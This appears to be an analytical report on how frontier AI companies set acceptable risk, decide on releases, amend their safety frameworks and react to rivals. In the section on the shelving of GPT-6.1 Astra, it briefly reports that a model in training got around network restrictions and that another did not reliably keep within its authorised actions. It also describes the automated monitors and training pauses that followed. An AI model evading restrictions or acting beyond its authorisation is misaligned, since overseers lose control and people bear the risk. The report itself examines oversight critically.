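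Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied an upper limit on an experiment's risk of global catastrophe by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, so the limit alone could not justify going ahead. Kent accepted that the true risk was probably zero, but argued that anyone who relies only on an upper limit has to be willing to proceed even if the risk is that high.

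He then compared the collider with British policy on radiation. The National Radiological Protection Board expected nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million a year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so he divided the permitted probability by a billion. This gives a permitted yearly chance of killing everyone of 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. He thought the limit should be far lower, because societies treat a single large disaster as at least as bad as the same number of deaths in separate events.

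Kent's limit also leaves out future generations. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living 100 years, a disaster now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives at full value lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent called this step controversial, since it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born.

A rule that allows a one-in-a-million yearly risk to each person would, read literally, also allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone at once, which is a billion times higher than Kent's limit.

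Kent's argument applies to AI in principle, because Anthropic counts "existential threats" among the catastrophic risks its policy covers. But there are several reasons to doubt that his number also applies. One is that he starts from the radiation rule. The British limits for dangerous goods are looser, and scaling them up in the same way gives 1 in 6 trillion a year as acceptable and 1 in 60 billion as unacceptable. Existing policy could therefore support several numbers besides Kent's, although all of them are tiny.

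Another reason is that AI developers lack the kind of evidence the physicists had. The physicists could use billions of years of natural collisions to set an upper bound on the risk, but developers' tests only set a lower bound on a model's abilities. No developer could show that a release had less than a 1 in 60 billion chance of leading to extinction, so any of these limits would ban every model that could conceivably lead to it. Kent replied to a similar complaint about science in general that nobody should assume every interesting experiment has to go ahead, but he accepted that a policy would need rethinking if it proved impossible to apply consistently.

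Kent conceded the most serious objection, which is that a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives could offset a small chance of catastrophe. This argument is much easier to make for AI than for a physics experiment, because AI might help with disease or other threats to human survival. But he insisted that a company making it has to admit that the risk is real and defend it as worth taking, and can't also call the risk negligible.

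Some policymakers at the laboratories preferred an "asteroid test", which would allow a man-made risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced, arguing that an industry is not entitled to kill 10,000 people a year without their consent just because everyone dies eventually.

Kent's number would make a poor legal limit, but multiplying a catastrophe's probability by the deaths it would cause is a useful check on probabilities that sound small. At today's population, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, and a company that accepted that chance would be accepting those deaths. Kent also wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. Both ideas would work for AI whatever the limit.

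### Whether to use numbers at all

The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply them. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

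In the biology example, suppose the true number of groups trying to make a weapon could be anywhere from 2 to 200, and the model's help to each could be ten times smaller or larger than the experts think. The yearly risk then lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The low end is the level that Britain accepts for dangerous goods, and the high end is 100 times the level it rejects. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare and novel catastrophes may yield a very broad range rather than a clear line. A company that wanted to release a model could choose an estimate near the bottom of the range, and its choice would look scientific because it was based on a number.

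Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. Until risk estimates improve, they argue, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would use its risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, together with expert judgement and engineering principles such as using several independent safeguards. It would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which it can test more reliably. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, but it would not automatically have to stop.

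Even so, they see advantages in numerical risk thresholds. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would show whether a company was being far stricter about biological risks than about hacking. A limit set in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide, once a valuable model was ready, that whatever risk it posed was acceptable.

The proposal's weakness is that a company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates showed to be too lax, if it thought the model's benefits were large or had good reason to distrust the estimates. The estimates are so uncertain that a company will nearly always have some reason to distrust them. The proposal suggests having regulators check the estimates, or asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack so that no one person can steer the result. Requiring the company to publish its reasons whenever it overrides an estimate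 would also help.

Collman and colleagues are much harsher about the companies. They reviewed five frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None included the amount of remaining risk the company would accept or a process for assigning probabilities. In their view, the frameworks rest on an unstated assumption that any danger they do not address is small enough to ignore. They illustrate this by inserting "we believe" and "assessed as" into the companies' sentences where a judgement had been presented as a fact.

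Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion, which Anthropic's policy of March 2025 left out of the company's commitments because it was not well enough understood. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that the threats it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. In their view, Anthropic could justify leaving persuasion out only by claiming that the risk was below a stated percentage, which it would then have to defend.

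Parts of their criticism are out of date. They accuse companies of treating test results as the upper limit of what a model can do, but OpenAI, in its 2025 framework, treats them as a lower limit. Anthropic now promises to analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards, for each threat and overall. But the main criticism still applies to the wording in the table above. Reviewers also graded twelve companies' frameworks on how well they defined their risk tolerance, and none scored 25% or more.

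Collman and colleagues also predict that honest figures would show continued development to be reckless. That prediction depends on their belief that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI, which many developers would dispute. Their request for figures doesn't depend on that belief, since a company that thinks the risk is tiny could also publish its estimate and let others examine the reasoning. They admit that the figure for dangers nobody has thought of would be close to a guess, but they prefer a guess that the company revises to no figure. They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

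Campos and colleagues explain that a developer sets its tolerance for risk whenever it chooses its safeguards, even if it states no number, but most outsiders then cannot tell what that tolerance is. In the biology example, a company that settled for a filter stopping half of all attempts would have accepted a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, whether or not anyone there had calculated it.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit. Campos and colleagues agree, and add that the process should be democratic. Even the Frontier Model Forum holds that weighing the risks of frontier AI against its benefits requires public debate and that developers cannot settle the question themselves. Until a public body sets the limit, it depends on whoever inside each company decides whether the safeguards are "sufficient" or "adequate".

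## Who inside the company decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides or names someone else to do it. Google DeepMind leaves the judgement to a "corporate governance body". Other people gather evidence and give advice, but few of them can stop a release.

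### From the assessment to the decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly released model and some that only employees use. The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide what the company may go on to develop or release. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors.

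The reports are published on a schedule, so Anthropic can release a new model between them. The officer still has to approve the release, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the Trust has to consent to the release.

They do have to approve a Risk Report if marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from rivals' models, plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose power this rule limits, decides questions of interpretation, which would include whether a role is major. The officer also approves releases, oversees how the company carries out the policy and receives complaints about violations. As a partial check, employees can complain to an executive who does not report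 to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a director.

OpenAI's 2025 framework separates advice from approval more clearly. Employees compile one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has named, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership picks the group's chair and can decide without the group. It also appoints the members for one-year terms, so an adviser who keeps objecting could lose the seat within a year.

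The group also depends on the people who test the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework would not have prevented such a change, because it lets the company's leadership decide what resources go toward carrying out the framework.

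The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board itself can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) went further in an update for that year's AI summit in Paris, saying the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to trace. Its February 2025 framework required a governance body to find the safety case adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored a version from later that year, found that it mentioned governance reviews but named no specific body to conduct them. In the table, "not identified" means these sources do not name anyone.

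| Step | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Internal specialists | Employees, in separate reports on abilities and safeguards | The company, as a safety case |
| Advises | Other employees and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, which may consult outside experts | Outside experts, if the company chooses |
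| Approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | A "corporate governance body" |
| Can veto or reverse | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards | Board can reverse a decision; its safety committee can delay a release | Not identified |
| Hears an appeal | No appeal body; employees can report breaches of the policy | No appeal body; employees can raise concerns about breaches or how the company applies the framework | Not identified |
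| Amends the framework | Chief executive and officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or the named person decides | The company; approving body not identified |

The complaint channels do not let anyone appeal a release decision. Anthropic's employees can anonymously report a breach of the company's policy, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board gets quarterly updates. But an employee who thinks a release is reckless even though it complies with the policy has no breach to report. That employee could still speak publicly, since Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to prevent it. A hospital that fears a cyberattack has no channel under either company's framework.

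### Who can change the rules

A company that can amend its framework can accept more risk without violating it. Anthropic's board has to approve any change, but the Trust only has to be consulted. At OpenAI, the person who accepts the residual risk can also approve a change to the rules for accepting it.

OpenAI has a different procedure for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with Californian and European law. The company's lawyers oversee the updates. The Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU, see material changes "for oversight". The public may have to wait up to 30 days to read about a change.

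Amendments can weaken a framework or strengthen it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from a prompt that got around the safeguards than from stolen weights. In April 2026, it gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had also promised to show the full Risk Report to all employees with regular clearance, but in July 2026 it changed this to at least 200 employees because some of the information was so sensitive. Anthropic published its reasons for each change, but outsiders had no formal say beforehand.

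xAI provides a more troubling example. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework came out the following month without those thresholds. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it meant that the company never had to apply them to the model.

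A framework can also fall behind the models. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI had tightened its security in the meantime, so its practice was ahead of its written rules. That is safer than the reverse, but it left outsiders to judge the company's most dangerous model so far against an outdated text.

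### Trusts, charities and public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal structures meant to protect their missions from commercial pressure. How far outsiders can rely on these structures depends on who has a legal duty to whom, and who can sue if someone neglects it.

Both businesses are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. This lets directors give up some profit for safety. However, the balancing rule creates no duty to the people affected or to those who would gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors satisfy the rule if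 their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it.

Anthropic's stock market listing has allowed far more investors to sue its directors for neglecting public safety. An investment fund with $2 million in shares could bring such a lawsuit, but a patient harmed in a cyberattack could not unless the patient also owned enough stock. Any claim by the patient for compensation would be a separate matter.

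Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company influence over its board. The trustees were to choose a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. Because it is a purpose trust, the trustees must pursue a stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, rather than serve named beneficiaries. Under the original design, the company and some groups of large, long-term shareholders could enforce the trust in court, but the public could not. A large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent.

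The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It can eventually replace directors who approve too much risk, but this is a slow way to influence an imminent release. Its newer power to request a review does not guarantee a quick answer either. External reviewers receive the Risk Report up to a week after the board and the Trust do. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, but the policy does not require the company to wait for their comments.

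A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. It appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation, and the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it agreed conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under these conditions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. The committee can also halt a release even if the company's guidelines would allow it. These conditions give the committee more power than the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes.

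The Foundation also held about a quarter of the business after the reorganisation. A profitable release would increase the money it can spend on charity, so its directors have a financial reason to favour release even if they gain nothing personally. The Trust's members have no such endowment to protect, but they have less direct power over releases.

The directors of a charity must serve its charitable purpose. State attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf, and private citizens generally cannot, so an attorney general is the closest thing to an outside enforcer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the suit may not rest on charity law, because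 attorneys general can sue under many other laws. A lawsuit also comes after the event, and Bonta answers to California voters, not to people in other countries.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. DeepMind has no equivalent trust or charity above it.

### How twelve companies compare

Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, wrote the main comparison of these arrangements, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process, with the four areas weighted equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it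 never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall.

Governance had the widest gap between the median score for companies' promises, 20%, and the 75% that a company would have scored by copying the best practices among them. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, while OpenAI scored 35% and Google DeepMind 12%.

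| Governance practice | Highest score | What most frameworks offered |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Median of 0% |
| Committee that advises management | OpenAI, 90% | Few had a standing body |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42, 90% | Median of 0% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine of twelve scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven of twelve scored 0%, including OpenAI |

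This gap is hard to blame on immature science. A company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or have internal auditors check whether managers followed the rules, and other industries have done both for decades. Risk analysis, where even the best practices combined scored only 39%, is harder because nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic well.

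OpenAI earned 90% for its advisory group but only 50% for having someone who can challenge management, because the leadership can act without the group. Anthropic earned 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell whether the officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. Version 3.4 gives the officer a share of the final decision, which makes it harder for the officer to challenge decisions independently.

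The study scores what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one that promises a lot could score well. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also show only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works, and reasonable people could score vague wording differently.

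The researchers also had some stake in the results. Three of them, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, helped write the risk management framework that supplied the study's criteria, and SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, which ranked third. The researchers disclosed their role at G42 and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for bias. The scores cover the 2025 frameworks, not Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which included the Trust's new powers over external review, or OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack.

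### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back.

This is evidence that internal control can work. OpenAI found a problem before release and gave up the revenue from a new flagship model, at least for a time. The decision looks like more than publicity, because the company had also slowed work that customers never see. In August, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site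 IT之家.

OpenAI has also given employees a clearer power to stop training than its 2025 framework gives the Safety Advisory Group over a release, where the group can only make recommendations. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams, which are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

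But the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI would behave under greater pressure. The company had begun releasing an earlier Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September, so it already had a new product to sell. It was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. The test would be harder for a company that had no other new model, faced a rival about to overtake it, and had found a problem that nobody outside knew about.

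Outsiders also cannot tell who stopped the release. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against it, the board's committee may have intervened, or the chief executive may have acted alone. If the committee overruled a reluctant chief executive, the check worked despite commercial pressure, but if the chief executive made the choice unprompted, a successor might choose differently.

OpenAI's November account does not specify which decisions went to whom. It says the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviewed every covered deployment. The November post's looser wording may only reflect its wider subject, which also includes research and internal use.

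Outsiders also cannot see when the leadership overruled an objection and released a model. If the advisory group objected to five releases and the leadership overruled it four times, the public would hear only about the one cancelled launch and might conclude that the system worked. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, but not for models it never deploys. Without those results, outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was, or whether the model met the same standard as those OpenAI did release.

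In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its safety work from inside the company. Their first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they may reveal a lot about the models but not how the leadership decides on a release. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

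thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which limit what the public can learn about decisions inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an employee told Apollo that the leadership had overruled its safety advisers, Apollo therefore couldn't publish that on the employee's word alone.

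OpenAI could disclose much of this without revealing how its models work. For each major model, including those it holds back, the company could publish the advisory group's recommendation, the name of the person who made the final decision, and whether the board's committee reviewed that decision.

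## How rivals raise the risk a company will accept

Whoever has the final say on a release also has to consider what competitors already sell. Several frameworks let a company use weaker safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with less protection. The justification is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If anyone can get the same help with a weapon from a rival's chatbot, a company protects few people by strictly filtering its own.

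How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it assesses whether a model gives a novice more help than the tools of 2021 did. A rival's latest model is a moving baseline, because each new release can raise it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this as a choice between comparing a model with a world before modern AI and with the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline applies.

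### What the clauses allow

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred to rivals' models, openly or by implication. The table shows the wording at that time.

| Company | Comparison with rivals | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to regulate |
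| OpenAI | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its own safeguards, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security | It may adjust its security level |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe | Without this, the model does not reach the critical threshold |
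| Microsoft | The model adds ability beyond existing tools, including open-weight models | A small addition counts for less |
| Amazon | The model gives "material" help beyond public research and existing tools | A small addition counts for less |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It says it would first confirm rigorously that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*) and share information to support that claim. These conditions would stop OpenAI from being the first to lower its standards, but it could still keep lowering them as a rival's standards fell, provided its own stayed higher.

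Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with rivals' models earlier, when they decide whether it is dangerous enough to need special treatment. A model that adds little to what rivals offer may never cross that threshold. The company then has no safeguards to relax and nothing to announce, so outsiders are less likely to notice.

The case for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival is strongest when the rival's model has open weights, because anyone can download and run them and nobody can recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but finds that most evaluations still don't measure this systematically. A rival that runs its model on its own servers can soon fix a weak filter, and a company that had relaxed its safeguards in response would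 then have the weaker protection.

Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, a baseline that improves as the industry does. The AI clauses instead let the least careful competitor lower the baseline.

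### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause alone

Anthropic's exception for rivals was originally narrow. In 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it broadened the exception to cover any developer that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's main promise was still to pause if it could not keep its own risks acceptable.

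Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. Anthropic worried that the least careful rivals would set the pace, and it also argued that if it paused alone, it would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation.

Anthropic had other reasons too. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Some future safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to build alone.

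Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the replacement, an appendix of commitments about competitors. Two of them could require a delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and wait until it does. Under a third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

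These commitments don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The second commitment depends on *all* the relevant competitors, so it lapses if even one is careless. The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. Under version 3.4, either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. A model could help people make biological weapons long before it reached that threshold. To address that risk, Anthropic relies on a separate promise to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever its rivals do.

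Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it added a sentence saying so in April 2026. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous too, and the risk from the whole industry is high, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models with theirs, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

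### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who denied that the company had made a U-turn. Kaplan did not think it made sense to commit to stopping alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic would probably lose its relevance, he argued, in a situation where its own work was adding no risk.

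Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, argued more broadly against binding promises, because a company that sets its conditions years ahead knows too little to choose them well and may end up bound to a costly pause that nobody thinks useful. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

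The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should admit it would not keep the promise, but complained that people had relied on it. Anthropic employees had cited the policy when critics asked what would make the company stop, and the AI safety advocate Oliver Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that he and many other employees had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

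Mowshowitz also feared that "you should see the other guy" would become an excuse for almost any release. The 2024 clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only on the grounds that the risk it added would be small. He reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to reach a dangerous level first, even when the added risk is large. His reading is correct for a close race, but the appendix still calls for a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

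Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the change for GovAI, viewed it negatively at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third, partly because the second would tempt the company to claim that its added risk was small when it wasn't. The old thresholds had created a similar temptation, since admitting that a model had crossed one could force a very expensive response.

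Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Existing protections stayed in place, but Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a set level of ability.

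The change gives outsiders more information but less protection. If a company publishes a report acknowledging a high risk, voters or legislators may act, but the report alone does not stop the release. The old promise might not have stopped a release either, but breaking it would have embarrassed the company, so the company had a reason to prepare.

### How small increases add up

Suppose every company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If the first model carries a risk R, the limit after *n* further releases is:

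R × 1.1ⁿ

Suppose a rule lets each company release a model up to 10% riskier than the previous one, and the first model's risk is R. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk reaches about 2.6 times R after ten more releases and 6.7 times R after twenty, without any company breaking the rule. If R was a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, ten more releases would raise the chance to about 1 in 39,000. If each company instead had to stay within 10% of the first model's risk, the limit would never rise above 1.1 times R.

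The figure of 2.6 also assumes that the models are substitutes, so an attacker uses only the most helpful one. But some harms grow with the number of models and users. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness. Weaker safeguards at a second company then put a second group of customers at risk. If the risks of all eleven models added up, the total would be about 18.5 times R. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

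Standards can also fall suddenly if one company's careless release leads several others to relax their safeguards at once. To justify relaxing, each company would have to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold. It knows much less about a competitor's model, and companies often keep their safeguards confidential. OpenAI's reports on its safeguards include the baseline risk from other companies' models, but they rely on public evidence about those companies' safeguards. A company that overestimates the danger of a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards will think it has permission to relax when it doesn't.

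### The unilateralist's curse

Rivalry can make a dangerous release more likely even if every company is careful and wants to do the right thing. Suppose five companies can each build the same kind of unsafe model. Each company assesses the model independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong and releases the model is about 41%.

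When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Adding more companies makes it worse, even if they are careful. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be 65%.

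In practice, companies don't judge risk independently, because they use similar tests, hire from the same small field and sometimes consult the same outside evaluators. A flaw in a shared test could therefore mislead all of them. The table compares the case in which five companies judge independently with two other cases. The middle row assumes a 50% chance that all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, and that otherwise they judge independently.

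| How the companies judge | Chance that at least one releases | Chance that all five release |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half the time on the same evidence | 25% | 5% |
| Always on the same evidence | 10% | 10% |

Correlated judgements therefore make it less likely that anyone releases the model, but much more likely that everyone does. The competitor clauses can make both outcomes more likely. When five companies judge independently, there is a greater chance that one of them releases the model by mistake, and that release then gives the other four a reason to relax their own safety standards.

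Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that a member of such a group should give weight to the others' restraint. If the five companies released a model only when at least three thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to under 1%. However, a cautious majority could also block a safe and useful model. Under the competitor clauses, a company instead responds to the one rival that went ahead, without taking account of those that held back.

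### When a lone pause helps outsiders

Anthropic's best reply is that its restraint may not make anyone safer. Suppose a careful company could release a model now with a 2% chance of catastrophe, or pause and reduce the chance to 1%. A careless rival's model would carry a 4% chance. Suppose also that only the leading model matters, and that the rival can take the lead only if the careful company pauses. If *q* is the chance of that happening, the risk with a pause is:

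(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 4% = 1% + *q* × 3%

The pause reduces the risk only if *q* is below one in three. In a close race, *q* could easily be higher, and the pause would then leave outsiders worse off.

The answer changes if both companies will release their models anyway and the risks add up. Releasing now would bring the total risk to about 6%, while pausing first would bring it to about 5%, so the pause helps whatever the rival does. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that depend on who leads, such as AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, and weaker for accidents and other harms that each company's product causes separately.

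Every developer can make the same argument, and each may sincerely believe it is the most careful. If five companies believe this, at least four are wrong. Outsiders bear the risk of these mistakes but have little way of knowing which company, if any, is right.

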